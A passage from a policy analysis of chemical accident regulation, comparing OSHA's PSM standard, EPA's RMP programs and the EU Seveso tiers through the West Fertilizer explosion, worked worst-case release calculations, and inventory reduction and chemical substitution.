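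The amount that detonated was about 2% of the 1,250-tonne threshold. It was also far below the 250 to 500 tonnes that Wilson had thought necessary for an explosion, which shows the danger of assuming that the smallest amount involved in a past accident is the least that can explode.

OSHA's blast calculation for reactive chemicals, which gives a threshold of about 2,550 pounds for TNT, would have produced a far lower threshold for ammonium nitrate. If ammonium nitrate is about a third as powerful as TNT, a reasonable assumption for a rough estimate, the threshold would be 7,650 pounds (3.5 tonnes), and the building contained at least ten times that amount.

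The same calculation suggests that 30 tons exploding would have produced 2.3 psi, the pressure OSHA used, about 650 feet away. The apartment building, the nursing home and the intermediate school were all within that distance. This is only an order-of-magnitude check, because the strength of the blast depends on how much of the pile detonated and how efficiently. But it suggests that for sites this close to homes, a threshold of a few tonnes would be more realistic than one of more than a thousand.

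### Executive Order 13650 and the recommendations

On 1 August 2013, President Obama signed Executive Order 13650, which told federal agencies to improve the safety and security of chemical sites. The Department of Homeland Security, EPA and the Department of Labor led the work. Later that month the group published advice on storing ammonium nitrate safely, which it reissued with more detail in June 2015.

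In December 2014, OSHA gave its inspectors new guidance on the 1971 standard. The guidance listed the kinds of business likely to have ammonium nitrate and explained which coatings keep wooden bins from absorbing it. OSHA also tried to narrow the retail exemption in 2015, but a court stopped it. These measures clarified the existing rules, but none added ammonium nitrate to the PSM or RMP list.

The Chemical Safety Board completed its report in January 2016. Besides the two listings, it called on OSHA to bring the 1971 standard into line with the National Fire Protection Association's newer code and suggested regular inspections in the regions with the most fertiliser depots. The report led to 19 recommendations to various bodies (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *West Fertilizer Explosion and Fire*). All were still open a year later. The board can investigate accidents but cannot enforce its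 recommendations (The Texas Tribune, 2016).

EPA has amended the RMP rule several times since then without adding ammonium nitrate, and its 2026 proposal would leave the thresholds unchanged. OSHA still lists its revision of the PSM standard as a long-term action. More than thirteen years after the explosion, storing ammonium nitrate fertiliser in any quantity still does not bring a depot under either rule.

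### The arguments over listing

The Chemical Safety Board argued that the EPA should list ammonium nitrate because it behaves unpredictably in a fire, depots keep large quantities of it, and accidents continue in the United States and abroad. The Board also stressed the depots' locations, identifying 19 other Texas sites that held more than 10,000 pounds and were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home. The Texas Tribune reported that 83% of 40 Texas storage sites were within a quarter of a mile of a home.

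The company's record gives some support for listing ammonium nitrate. EPA cited the company for failing to renew its ammonia plan in 2004, and the company then hired an insurance company to write a new one. When Texas inspectors found in 2006 that it lacked an air permit for ammonia, it set up maintenance and inspection programmes. The owners seem to have responded when a regulator told them what the law required, so a listing might have led them to examine the ammonium nitrate too.

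The ammonia plan is also the best evidence that listing ammonium nitrate might not have helped much. The company carried out the required review for ammonia, a regulated chemical, and still overlooked fire. A similar review of the ammonium nitrate could have been just as superficial, particularly if nobody from EPA had checked it.

Adding ammonium nitrate to the PSM list alone would have made no difference at West, because the retail exemption would have applied to it as well. An EPA listing with a threshold of a few tonnes would have covered the site and required the company to plan for emergencies, which matters because 12 of the 15 people who died were responding to the fire.

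Enforcing the 1971 standard is the main alternative. The Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with it. However, OSHA inspected so few fertiliser depots that it is hard to know how many complied. The standard has serious weaknesses. It permits wooden bins if a coating or lining keeps the ammonium nitrate out of the wood, although coated wood still burns. It requires sprinklers only for bagged stocks of more than 2,500 tons, about 40 times the most that the building at West contained.

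Requiring non-combustible bins and sprinklers for much smaller stocks would address the causes of this accident more directly than listing ammonium nitrate would. OSHA could use the existing 1,000-pound threshold or set a higher one for sprinklers, whose cost would be hard to justify for a few bags. An EPA listing would also help because it brings emergency planning duties, but neither measure would achieve much without more inspections than OSHA carried out before 2013.

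### Beirut and Tennessee

On 4 August 2020, ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at the port of Beirut, killing more than 200 people. The authorities had stored about 2,750 tonnes there for years. This was more than twice Seveso's lower-tier quantity for fertiliser grade and above the upper-tier quantity of 2,500 tonnes for technical grade. Almost any threshold would have identified the warehouse as dangerous, but Lebanese officials already knew about the stock and had exchanged letters about it without removing it. A threshold can correct such a failure only if someone enforces the duties it triggers.

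An explosion at Accurate Energetic Systems, an explosives manufacturer in Tennessee, killed 16 people at the plant in October 2025. OSHA's PSM standard covered the plant because it applies to the manufacture of explosives in any quantity. EPA's original listing would also have covered it if a single process had contained more than 5,000 pounds of Division 1.1 explosives, which is likely at such a plant. Restoring that listing would give neighbours and local responders more information but add little protection for the workers, whom the PSM standard already covers.

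## How duties rise with quantity or consequence

OSHA sets one threshold for each chemical and applies the whole PSM standard to any process that reaches it. EPA also sets one threshold for each chemical but divides the processes above it into three levels, partly by whether a release could reach the public. Seveso has two thresholds, and a site that reaches the upper one has more duties. As a result, a fairly small ammonia plant has far more to do in the United States than in Europe, while a very large one faces some European duties that have no close American equivalent.

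### The two tiers of Seveso

Under the European Union's directive, operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and must be able to prove this to the authorities at any time. They must notify the authorities of their dangerous substances, the quantities, and anything nearby that could cause or worsen an accident. They must also write a major-accident prevention policy that sets out the company's aims and its managers' responsibilities.

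The main additional duty in the upper tier is the safety report. Lower-tier operators have to state a policy and carry it out, while upper-tier operators also have to identify the accidents that could happen and demonstrate that the site's design, maintenance and emergency plans deal with them. The authority examines the report and gives the operator its conclusions before a new site starts up.

| Duty | Lower tier | Upper tier |
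|---|---|---|
| Notification | Yes | Yes |
| Prevention policy | Yes, reviewed at least every five years | Yes, reviewed at least every five years |
| Safety management system | Yes, or other suitable arrangements | Yes |
| Safety report | No | Yes, reviewed at least every five years |
| Emergency plans | No | Internal and external, tested at least every three years |
| Public information | Permanently available, including online | Also sent to people who could be affected, at least every five years |
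| Normal maximum interval between site visits | Three years | One year |

The operator writes the internal emergency plan for action on the site. Public authorities write the external plan for the surrounding area within two years of receiving the necessary information. They can decide that an external plan is unnecessary if the safety report justifies it, for example by showing that no major accident could reach beyond the site boundary. An upper-tier site's duties can therefore be reduced if the possible consequences are limited, but the directive does not require an external plan for a lower-tier site, even if it is next to a school.

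In both tiers, authorities must identify sites so close together that an accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious, and the operators must then exchange information. Land-use planning also applies to both tiers, but a lower-tier operator has to supply information about its risks only when the authority asks.

### Inspecting the lower tier

Authorities normally visit an upper-tier site about once a year and a lower-tier site about once every three years. They can depart from these intervals if they base their inspections on a systematic appraisal of hazards, which must consider each site's potential impact and compliance record. They can then visit a badly run lower-tier site more often and leave a well-run one for longer than three years.

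Before inspecting a lower-tier site, the authority also has less information about it, and may know little beyond what is in the notification. There is no safety report, and the operator has to submit its prevention policy only if national law requires it. Oversight therefore relies more on inspection in the lower tier than in the upper tier, although lower-tier sites are normally inspected only a third as often.

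Under the directive, authorities cannot wait for a report before inspecting a site, and they must return within six months if they find an important breach. In either tier, they must close all or part of a site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. These legal requirements do not show how often inspectors actually visit or how thorough they are. Even so, a three-year interval is much shorter than the 28 years between OSHA's last inspection at West and the explosion.

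### EPA's three programs

Congress let EPA take account of differences in size, operations and processes when it set the duties of covered sites. EPA used this discretion in 1996 to create three levels of duties.

The tests are in eCFR's *§ 68.10 Applicability*, part of the government's online edition of federal rules. A process qualifies for Program 1 if it meets all three of these conditions:

- In the five years before the company submits its plan, no accidental release from the process caused death, injury or an environmental clean-up outside the site.
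- The worst-case distance, which the company calculates using EPA's assumptions, is shorter than the distance to any school, hospital or other "public receptor".
- The company has coordinated its emergency procedures with local responders.

A process that fails any of these tests belongs in Program 3 if the PSM standard covers it or if it is in one of ten listed industries, such as oil refining and pulp milling. All other processes are in Program 2. (The current text of the Program 2 and 3 tests refers to the wrong paragraphs, because EPA inserted three new ones in 2024 without updating the references. It has proposed a correction.)

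EPA's program levels apply to individual processes rather than whole sites. *Applicability of Program Levels* explains that one process's level does not affect another's, so a single factory could have processes in all three. Under Seveso, by contrast, one large tank can put the whole establishment in the upper tier.

A Program 1 process still needs a worst-case analysis, an accident history and an entry in the plan that the company files with EPA at least every five years. However, it has no accident-prevention duties under the rule, according to EPA's 2025 paperwork estimate, *Risk Management Program Requirements and Petitions to Modify the List*. Sites with only Program 1 processes are a minority of those that file plans.

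Program 2 has seven prevention duties, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011): safety information, a hazard review, operating procedures, training, maintenance, compliance audits and incident investigation. EPA intended this shorter list mainly for simpler processes at smaller businesses. Program 3 is almost identical to the PSM standard. As EPA describes it, Program 3 adds several duties that Program 2 omits:

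- reviewing changes to equipment or procedures before making them
- checking new or modified equipment before starting it up
- managing the safety of contractors
- involving employees in the programme
- issuing permits for welding and other work that produces flames or sparks

The 2024 amendments also extended employee participation to Program 2, with a deadline of May 2027.

Consequence separates Program 1 from Programs 2 and 3, but it has little to do with whether a process falls in Program 2 or Program 3. A farm supplier with 100,000 pounds of ammonia next to a village would be in Program 2 if it qualified for OSHA's retail exemption, because farm supply is not one of the ten industries. A refrigeration plant with 10,500 pounds in the same village would be in Program 3. The same tests would have put the ammonia tanks at West in Program 2.

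EPA drew the boundary this way because a company that already complies with the PSM standard has done nearly all the prevention work that Program 3 requires, so putting it in Program 3 costs little extra. This avoids duplication, but it means that OSHA's exemptions also weaken the protection that EPA's rule gives to neighbours.

A company can also place a process at a higher level than necessary, perhaps to show the community what it does to prevent accidents. But *RMP Program Elements*, a guide from Rhode Island's Department of Environmental Management, warns that the authorities may then enforce all the requirements of the higher level. A cautious company therefore has a legal reason to choose the lowest level it qualifies for, even if it already does more than that level requires.

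### One ammonia plant under three rules

An ammonia refrigeration plant shows how the three designs work, assuming that all its ammonia is in one connected system and that it has no other dangerous substances. OSHA and EPA both use a threshold of 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), while the European Union uses 50 tonnes for Seveso's lower tier and 200 tonnes for its upper tier. The table includes a plant at twelve times the American threshold so that one example falls in the lower tier.

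| Ammonia held | OSHA | EPA | Seveso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pounds (2.3 tonnes), half the threshold | General duty only | General duty only | Not covered |
| 10,500 pounds (4.8 tonnes), just above it | Full PSM standard | Program 3, or Program 1 if it meets the tests | Not covered |
| 120,000 pounds (54 tonnes), twelve times | Full PSM standard | Program 3, or Program 1 if it meets the tests | Lower tier |
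| 500,000 pounds (227 tonnes), fifty times | Full PSM standard | Program 3, or Program 1 if it meets the tests | Upper tier |

In the United States, almost all the change in duties comes between the first two rows. The plant with 10,500 pounds needs a full hazard analysis, written procedures, maintenance records and a plan filed with EPA. In Europe, the same plant would hold less than a tenth of the lower-tier quantity and have no duties under Seveso, although national law may impose some.

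The American duties stay the same from the second row to the last, while the potential harm grows much larger. Based on the relationship in Delaware's tables for toxic gases, a release fifty times as large would reach very roughly eight times as far, and the circle in which people could be at risk would have nearly seventy times the area.

A larger quantity means more work, even though the list of duties stays the same. A plant with 500,000 pounds probably has more vessels, pipes and valves to analyse and maintain, and EPA's worst-case analysis will show more people within reach of a release. The plant is also less likely to qualify for Program 1, because its worst-case release would reach farther and the nearest public place must be beyond that distance.

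A process at a remote plant can qualify for Program 1 even though the PSM standard covers it, and EPA's *Process that meets Program 1 requirements and Program 3 applicability* confirms that it is then subject only to Program 1. The plant still has to run the full prevention programme for OSHA, so it saves much less than the difference between EPA's two levels suggests. A company saves more from Program 1 if its chemical is on EPA's list but not OSHA's.

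At 227 tonnes, the European plant has duties that its American counterpart lacks. It must submit a safety report for the authority to examine, and the authority must normally write an external emergency plan and visit every year. Its neighbours also receive instructions on what to do in an accident without having to ask.

### What the levels cost

The available figures do not allow a clean comparison of the burden at each level. OSHA's estimate of about 257 hours a year per establishment covers only collecting and recording information for the PSM standard. In its 2026 proposal, EPA estimated the paperwork for the RMP rule at 136,465 hours and $19.0 million a year for 14,226 respondents, or just under ten hours and about $1,330 each.

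The gap arises partly because, when a site comes under both rules, EPA assigns the ongoing cost of accident prevention to OSHA's standard and counts only the additional work, such as the worst-case analysis and the plan. The workload also varies around the annual average, since many companies submit a plan only once every five years.

Before renewing its estimates in 2025, EPA sent questionnaires to seven facilities and received four replies, too few to show whether the figures are right for more than 11,000 facilities. One facility thought the estimate for documenting its prevention programme was too low because it left out time for technical staff and engineers. EPA considered the differences minor and did not change its estimates. None of these estimates includes the cost of repairing or replacing equipment.

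That cost can be much larger than the cost of the paperwork. EPA expects its 2026 proposal to save companies between $245 million and $251 million a year before counting the costs it adds. About $214 million of this would come from cutting the duty to study and adopt safer technologies, which the 2024 amendments added to the Program 3 hazard analysis. The most expensive requirements therefore appear to be concentrated at the highest level, although EPA produced these figures to support cutting the duty.

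In the same proposal, EPA estimates that 2,257 small companies would save an average of $87,400 each over ten years, compared with $2,150 each for 590 small public bodies. It does not break these savings down by program level. The difference is probably due to the kinds of process each group runs, which suggests that size alone is a poor guide to what a rule will cost.

### A single line or several steps

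The strongest practical argument for a single threshold is that it is easy to apply, because an operator needs to know only one figure and nobody has to argue about which level a process belongs in. The work required also varies somewhat with the plant, since analysing a tank and a compressor takes less time than analysing a refinery.

A single threshold also suits a rule that protects workers. A worker beside an ammonia vessel could die in a release of 10,000 pounds or 500,000 pounds, but the number of neighbours in danger depends heavily on the quantity. OSHA therefore has less reason than EPA to distinguish between large and very large stocks.

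The main disadvantage of a single threshold is that all the duties begin at once. A refrigeration plant with 9,900 pounds has none of the PSM duties, while one with 10,000 has all of them. A company just above the threshold has a strong incentive to reduce its stock, but one with 500,000 pounds gains nothing under the PSM standard by cutting that to 250,000, even though its worst accident would be much less severe. The regulator also has to use the same quantity for light and heavy duties. A low threshold imposes the full cost on small companies, while a high one leaves medium-sized sites with no specific duties.

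A regulator that sets several thresholds can require something modest of medium-sized sites, such as a notification and a policy, and reserve the expensive duties for the largest. Inspectors can also concentrate on the sites that could do the most damage. In principle, the first threshold could then be very low, but Seveso's lower tier for ammonia starts at eleven times the quantity at which the full PSM standard applies.

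Each step also creates another threshold that companies can try to stay below. The plant with 227 tonnes of ammonia could remove 28 tonnes, or 12%, and leave the upper tier. By the Delaware relationship, this would shorten the reach of its worst toxic cloud by only about 7%. Yet the directive would no longer require a safety report or an external emergency plan, and the normal interval between inspections would rise from one year to three. The operator would have to tell the authority about the reduction in advance, but the authority could not use the directive to keep the site in the upper tier.

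EPA's test for Program 1 gives companies a better target than a round number of tonnes. To benefit, a company has to reduce or move its stock until a worst-case release would no longer reach any public place, which is closer to what the rule is meant to achieve. However, one school within reach of a release disqualifies a company just as an entire town would, and a company that has added no ammonia can lose Program 1 status because somebody builds a school nearby.

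Tiers of duties are probably better than a single threshold for protecting the public, provided that inspectors do not neglect the lower tiers. Basing the tiers on the consequences of an accident is better still in principle, but a site's duties then depend on the company's own modelling and not just on how much ammonia it holds.

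## Worst-case release scenarios

If a process holds more than EPA's threshold quantity of a substance, the company has to estimate how far the effects of a worst-case release would reach. EPA prescribes most of the assumptions, so two companies with the same tank should get similar distances. The company files the distance with EPA, along with the number of people who live within it. The distance also helps decide whether the process belongs in Program 1.

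### The prescribed accident

EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (2009) defines the worst case as the failure of a single vessel or pipe that releases the largest quantity and has effects at the greatest distance. The company does not have to explain how the failure could happen or estimate how likely it is.

If the vessel holds a toxic gas, the company assumes that all of it escapes at ground level within ten minutes. It assumes that a toxic liquid spills at once into a pool one centimetre deep and then evaporates, and that a flammable substance turns entirely into vapour and explodes. For toxic releases, it also assumes a wind speed of 1.5 metres per second and air in stability class F, in which a cloud thins out slowly. A company can use milder weather only if three years of local records show that conditions at the site were never this bad.

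Companies with Program 2 or 3 processes must also model at least one "alternative" scenario, an accident that is more likely than the worst case but would still have effects off site, if any such accident is possible.

| | Worst case | Alternative scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Contents of the largest vessel or pipe | Depends on the accident chosen |
| Toxic gas release | Over ten minutes | Depends on the accident chosen |
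| Wind and stability | 1.5 metres per second, class F | Typical local weather, or 3 metres per second and class D |
| Flammable substances | Explosion, measured to 1 psi | Explosion or fire |
| Safeguards credited | Passive only | Passive and active |

The distance runs to an "endpoint", beyond which a short exposure should not cause serious injury. For toxic substances, EPA (1999) took the endpoint from the second level of the Emergency Response Planning Guidelines wherever one existed, although it had declined to use the same guidelines to choose chemicals for its list. The second level is the concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious or irreversible harm. For chemicals without a guideline, EPA used one tenth of the IDLH, or of an estimate based on animal data. It kept the IDLH values from before 1994 because its Science Advisory Board had reviewed the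 method based on them.

These assumptions are much harsher than those behind OSHA's thresholds. OSHA's threshold of 1,500 pounds for chlorine appears to come from a calculation that gave a concentration of about 19 ppm at 100 metres. If the same quantity escaped under EPA's worst-case assumptions, the concentration would be roughly the same at 1.6 miles (2.6 kilometres), according to EPA's general table for heavy gases in built-up areas. EPA's separate table for chlorine uses more realistic modelling and might give a shorter distance. Even so, a release of the threshold quantity could endanger people far beyond the distance OSHA seems to have considered.

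### Which safeguards count

In the worst-case scenario, a company can count only passive safeguards, such as a dike around a tank or a building that encloses it. These work without power, moving parts or a decision by an operator. Sprinklers, scrubbers, emergency shutdown systems and other active safeguards count only in the alternative scenario.

Passive safeguards such as buildings and dikes can greatly reduce the release rate in a worst-case scenario. EPA calculated how fast carbon disulphide vapour would leave a building of 1,000 cubic metres after a spill indoors. The rate peaked at 13.7 pounds per minute, compared with 221 if the same pool formed outside. EPA rounded this reduction down, and lets companies assume that a building cuts the release rate from a liquid spill to 10% of the outdoor figure. If a dike would hold a toxic gas liquefied by refrigeration in a pool more than one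 centimetre deep, EPA lets the company model slower evaporation instead of a ten-minute release.

EPA also accepts "administrative controls", written procedures that limit how much a vessel may hold. A company with a tank that can hold 100,000 pounds and a rule against filling it more than halfway can model a release of 50,000 pounds. This gives companies credit for storing less, but unlike a dike, the limit works only if people follow the procedure.

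The company has much more freedom to choose the assumptions for the alternative scenario. In one of EPA's examples, a tank holds 20,000 pounds of ethyl ether, a flammable solvent. The company assumes that a two-inch pipe breaks off, 520 pounds escape each minute, and workers stop the leak after ten minutes. If the vapour caught fire, the flammable part of the cloud would reach less than 0.1 miles (160 metres). The worst case for the same tank is an explosion that, by EPA's formula, would produce an overpressure of 1 psi about 320 metres away.

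### The propane calculation

EPA gives this formula for the explosion of a flammable vapour cloud:

D = 17 × (0.1 × W × Hc / H_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in metres at which the overpressure falls to 1 psi, and W is the weight of fuel in kilograms. Hc is the energy released by burning a kilogram of the fuel, and H_TNT is the energy released by exploding a kilogram of TNT. The factor 0.1 means that only 10% of the fuel's energy goes into the blast. The calculation for 10,000 pounds of propane, EPA's threshold quantity, is as follows.

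1. At 2.2 pounds to the kilogram, W is 4,545 kilograms.
2. Propane releases 46,333 kilojoules per kilogram and TNT 4,680, so Hc / H_TNT is 9.9.
3. The blast is equivalent to 0.1 × 4,545 × 9.9, or about 4,500 kilograms of TNT.
4. The cube root of 4,500 is 16.5, and 17 × 16.5 gives about 280 metres.

With ten times as much propane, the cube root means that the distance only slightly more than doubles, to about 605 metres.

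EPA chose an overpressure of 1 psi because it can shatter windows and partly demolish houses, and the flying glass and falling debris can cause serious injuries. OSHA had used 2.3 psi for its reactive chemicals. With Delaware's constant for 2.3 psi, the same propane explosion would reach only about 160 metres.

The 10% yield is also a cautious assumption. According to the handbook EPA relied on, most major vapour cloud explosions have had yields between 1% and 10%, although a few estimates were higher. A yield of 1% would shorten the distance for 10,000 pounds to about 130 metres.

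The formula also gives very different distances for flammables that share a single threshold. An explosion of 10,000 pounds of hydrogen would reach about 385 metres. The same weight of tetrafluoroethylene, a gas used to make non-stick coatings, would reach about 85 metres, so the hydrogen would affect an area about twenty times as large.

### Equal quantities and unequal stakes

The number of people inside the circle depends on the site as well as the quantity. The following table applies the formula to propane in farmland with 10 residents per square kilometre and in a town with 4,000 per square kilometre.

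| Propane in the vessel | Distance to 1 psi | Area of the circle | Residents, farmland | Residents, town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 pounds | 281 metres | 0.25 km² | 2 or 3 | 990 |
| 100,000 pounds | 605 metres | 1.15 km² | 11 | 4,600 |
| 1,000,000 pounds | 1,303 metres | 5.3 km² | 53 | 21,000 |

The smallest vessel in the town holds a hundredth as much propane as the largest one in the countryside, but a release from it could reach almost twenty times as many people. It endangers nearly a thousand people, while the smallest vessel in the countryside, which has the same threshold status, endangers a few.

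The type of hazard matters even more. In one of EPA's examples, 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas, escapes in open country and reaches its endpoint at 3.6 miles (5.8 kilometres). That is about twenty times the distance for the same weight of propane.

The official count includes only residents. For schools, hospitals, offices and parks, the company ticks a box to show that at least one lies within the circle. The 665 pupils at the two damaged schools in West would have appeared as a single tick. An office district like the one around Buncefield could have a very low count even if thousands of people worked there on weekdays.

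### Is the worst case too implausible?

The prescribed worst case requires a tank to lose all its contents within minutes, in unusually still air, with every active safeguard out of action. EPA acknowledges in its guidance that the combination of conditions is rare and unlikely to last. EPA's tables give distances of up to 25 miles. A cloud drifting at 1.5 metres per second would take about seven and a half hours to travel that far, so the same calm weather would have to last most of the night. EPA describes results beyond about 6 to 10 miles as very coarse estimates and strongly urges communities not to base their emergency plans on the worst case.

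The circles can also frighten people more than they should, because a resident who sees only the total population inside one could easily misread it as a forecast of casualties. An explosion spreads in all directions, but a toxic cloud drifts downwind and covers only part of the circle. The population reported for a toxic release therefore includes everyone who might be at risk in some wind direction, and it can greatly exceed the number of people any one accident could harm.

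The third objection is that worst-case scenarios do not account for the probability of a release. A new tank and a corroded one of the same size in the same place have identical worst-case circles, so the result does not reflect how well a tank is maintained.

However, severe accidents sometimes happen in such conditions. In December 1970, a propane pipeline broke at Port Hudson, Missouri, and the cloud detonated. *Detonation of a Flammable Cloud Following a Propane Pipeline Break* models the plume in class F air with a wind of 8 feet per second (2.4 metres per second), which is close to EPA's worst-case weather. The accident shows that a propane cloud can detonate in a real release, though not that such explosions are common.

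The worst-case scenario may understate the severity of some accidents. For a toxic liquid, it assumes evaporation from a pool, so it does not represent a reaction inside the tank like the one at Bhopal. EPA acknowledges that its method can underestimate a release if a process is very hot or under very high pressure.

The calculation also considers only one vessel, although the threshold applies to the whole process. Ten connected tanks that each hold 9,000 pounds of propane together hold nine times the threshold, but the worst case is the loss of 9,000 pounds. EPA says the calculation covers only one vessel even if just a closed valve separates it from another. According to EPA's *Air dispersion models and accounting for multiple vessels*, companies need not consider how a release from one vessel might affect another. Yet the fires at CAPECO and Deer Park spread from tank to tank. Primatech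 reports that EPA has asked for comments on whether to count groups of small vessels, such as cylinders stored on racks, and that EPA cited numerous accidents involving them. EPA has kept the single-vessel definition.

Models also give different distances for the same release, and EPA's is not always the longest, contrary to what critics expect. For the ethylene oxide release, EPA's distance is 3.6 miles, while two other models give 2.2 and 2.7. But for an alternative scenario in which 500 pounds of chlorine escape each minute in a built-up area, EPA's table gives 0.4 miles and the same two models give 3.0 and 3.2. A company free to choose its model could therefore report a distance several times longer or shorter for the same accident.

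EPA's worst case is best defended as a way to compare sites rather than to predict accidents. Fixed assumptions make it harder for a company to shrink its worst-case circle by claiming that a failure is unlikely, and local officials can see which sites deserve attention first. The worst case also helps identify sites too remote to endanger the public. For emergency planning, EPA recommends the alternative scenarios, which are more realistic but depend heavily on which accident the company selects.

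### Safety reports and land-use planning in Europe

Seveso requires an upper-tier operator's safety report to give the probability of each possible major accident or the conditions in which it could occur, and does not prescribe one standard accident. This approach suits complicated sites better than EPA's formula does, but it makes sites harder to compare and relies more on the skill of the people who write and check the reports.

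Member states also use the European approach when they plan new development, because they must keep suitable distances between Seveso sites and homes, public buildings and busy roads. EPA's rule does not prevent new buildings, such as schools, inside its circle.

The directive lets each country choose its method for setting distances. Germany has traditionally based them on the consequences of a chosen accident. The Netherlands bases them on risk, and its usual limit for homes is a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident would kill a person who stayed at that spot. After the Toulouse explosion, France adopted a system that combines the probability of an accident with the severity of its effects.

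Whether planners use a consequence distance or a risk limit can change what a town may build. Suppose the 100,000-pound propane tank would explode once in two million years on average. A planner who used EPA's 1 psi circle as a consequence distance would keep new homes 605 metres away. Under the Dutch limit, the tank would not rule out homes anywhere, because nobody's annual risk of death from it could exceed one in two million. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the risk at homes close to the tank could exceed the limit. A risk-based method avoids leaving valuable land empty because of very unlikely accidents, but it needs reliable failure rates, which are hardest to obtain for rare disasters.

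### Who may see the scenarios

EPA originally intended the public to see the companies' plans, and *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* (Marx and Cornwell, 1996) described them as "publicly available". EPA considered putting them on the internet, but security agencies, including the FBI, warned that a searchable national collection of worst-case scenarios would help terrorists choose targets.

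The 1999 Act that exempted fuels also temporarily exempted the scenarios from the Freedom of Information Act and required the government to weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risk of attack. In August 2000, EPA and the Justice Department issued a rule allowing people to read the scenarios in federal reading rooms, where they can take notes but not make copies. Visitors can see the scenarios for up to ten sites a month, plus those for sites in the area where they live or work. After the attacks of September 2001, EPA took the rest of the plans off its website.

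The limits on public access mainly make it harder to assemble a national list of the sites with the most people in range. That is a reasonable security aim, but the limits also make it harder for journalists, researchers and residents to compare sites or notice that a company has chosen an unusually mild alternative scenario. The basic science is still public, and anyone who knows how much propane a tank holds can work out the 1 psi distance with a calculator.

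Later disputes have been about other information. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), a 2017 rule introduced new public disclosure requirements, but key provisions of the rule never took effect. EPA rescinded or modified some of its measures in 2019, then restored many of them in 2024. The 2024 version requires companies to disclose details such as a site's chemicals and accident history, on request, to people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of it. In February 2026, EPA proposed to change these provisions too.

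The reading rooms therefore remain the main way for the public to see the full scenarios in 2026. EPA also offers the Vulnerable Zone Indicator System, which tells people whether an address may be within reach of a reported release. Residents still have to visit a reading room to find out which accident the company modelled and how far it would reach.

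## Reducing inventories and substituting chemicals

A company can avoid coverage by the OSHA and EPA rules by keeping less of a listed chemical, making it only as needed, diluting it or replacing it. When OSHA issued the PSM standard in 1992, it expected small businesses to make some of these changes. Such changes often make the worst possible accident less severe, but some only move the danger to a road, a railway or a supplier. New Jersey and, at times, EPA have therefore directly required companies to study safer alternatives.

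### Four ways to stay below a threshold

The simplest way to reduce an inventory is to order less at a time. Suppliers commonly ship chlorine in containers that hold one US ton (2,000 pounds). A waterworks that uses 100 pounds a day and receives two containers every 40 days has at least 4,000 pounds on site after each delivery, well above EPA's threshold of 2,500. If it instead receives one container every 20 days, when no more than 500 pounds remains in the old one, the RMP rule no longer applies, though the waterworks still exceeds OSHA's threshold of 1,500. A fire that ruptured every container would then release much less chlorine. However, EPA's worst-case scenario is the failure of a single container, so the worst-case distance would not change.

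Making a chemical on demand can reduce the stock much further, by letting a plant use many tonnes a year while holding very little. A waterworks can make weak bleach by passing an electric current through salt water. DuPont developed a process that makes methyl isocyanate and consumes it almost immediately, which avoids the kind of storage tank that failed at Bhopal.

A site can avoid a rule that has a concentration limit by diluting the substance below that limit. EPA lists ammonia solutions only at 20% or above, and suppliers sell a 19% grade, which some power stations use to clean their exhaust gases. A weaker solution gives off less vapour when it spills, but the danger does not drop suddenly between 20% and 19%. Supplying the same amount of ammonia at 19% instead of the common 29% also means transporting about 50% more liquid.

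Replacing a chemical is the most complete change because it leaves none on site to release. The best-known example is Blue Plains, the wastewater plant that serves Washington, D.C. After the attacks of September 2001, it switched from chlorine gas, delivered in railway tank cars, to bleach. A full tank car holds 90 US tons of chlorine, 72 times EPA's threshold, whereas bleach is not on EPA's list.

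### How often thresholds cause these changes

The switch at Blue Plains removed the risk of a large chlorine cloud, but it is weak evidence that thresholds lead to such changes. The RMP rule had applied to stocks of that size since June 1999, and the plant still had its chlorine more than two years later. The plant seems to have switched when it did because of fear of an attack.

In its February 2026 proposal, EPA counted 12,396 registered facilities across the whole programme in 2014 and 11,510 in 2023, a net fall of 886, or 7%. The fall is hard to interpret because some of the facilities that left will have cut their stocks or changed chemicals, others will have closed, and new ones joined over the same period.

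EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the proposal says the agency wants to add voluntary questions about safer technologies to the deregistration form that sites file when they leave the programme. The answers would help, although a company that has replaced a dangerous chemical may be more willing to give them than one that has moved its stock elsewhere.

If thresholds influence how much companies store, there should be unusually many sites just below each one and unusually few just above it. No well-known study has tested this. EPA's database of plans can't be used to test it because sites below the threshold do not file. The inventory reports that companies submit under the 1986 planning law would be a better source, since that law's planning quantity for chlorine is only 100 pounds. A researcher could check them for an excess of sites reporting slightly less than 2,500 pounds. The 19% ammonia solution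 suggests that some companies do try to stay just outside a rule, but it involves concentration rather than the amount held.

### When the danger moves elsewhere

A company that stocks less of a chemical still needs the same amount of it. If the waterworks in the example orders one container at a time, the same weight of chlorine travels the same roads in twice as many trips. Less chlorine could escape in any one crash, but the extra trips make a crash more likely. The site's threshold status reflects the smaller stock at the waterworks but not the change in transport risk.

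A company that stores less of a chemical by taking more frequent rail deliveries may lower the risk at its own site without lowering the risk to towns along the line. In January 2005, a train collision at Graniteville, South Carolina, ruptured a tank car of chlorine and killed nine people. The OSHA and EPA thresholds do not apply to moving trains.

Replacing chlorine with bleach ends chlorine deliveries to the customer, but the bleach manufacturer usually still needs chlorine, so part of the danger moves to the supplier. This may be an improvement if a stock at one well-run plant in an industrial area replaces dozens of small stocks near homes, but it may not be if the supplier is in a crowded area and has to enlarge its storage.

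Bleach also takes up much more space than chlorine, so it would take roughly 35 tanker trucks of industrial-strength bleach to supply as much usable chlorine as one 90-ton tank car. More trucks probably mean more road accidents, but a bleach spill does not normally send a toxic cloud across a city. For a plant like Blue Plains, switching to bleach still looks very favourable.

The replacement can also be hazardous. In October 2016 a delivery of sulphuric acid went into a bleach tank by mistake at a plant in Atchison, Kansas. The two liquids reacted and released a cloud containing chlorine, and more than 140 people sought medical attention. Neither liquid is on EPA's list. The Seveso directive does cover strong bleach, from 100 tonnes, because it is very toxic to aquatic life.

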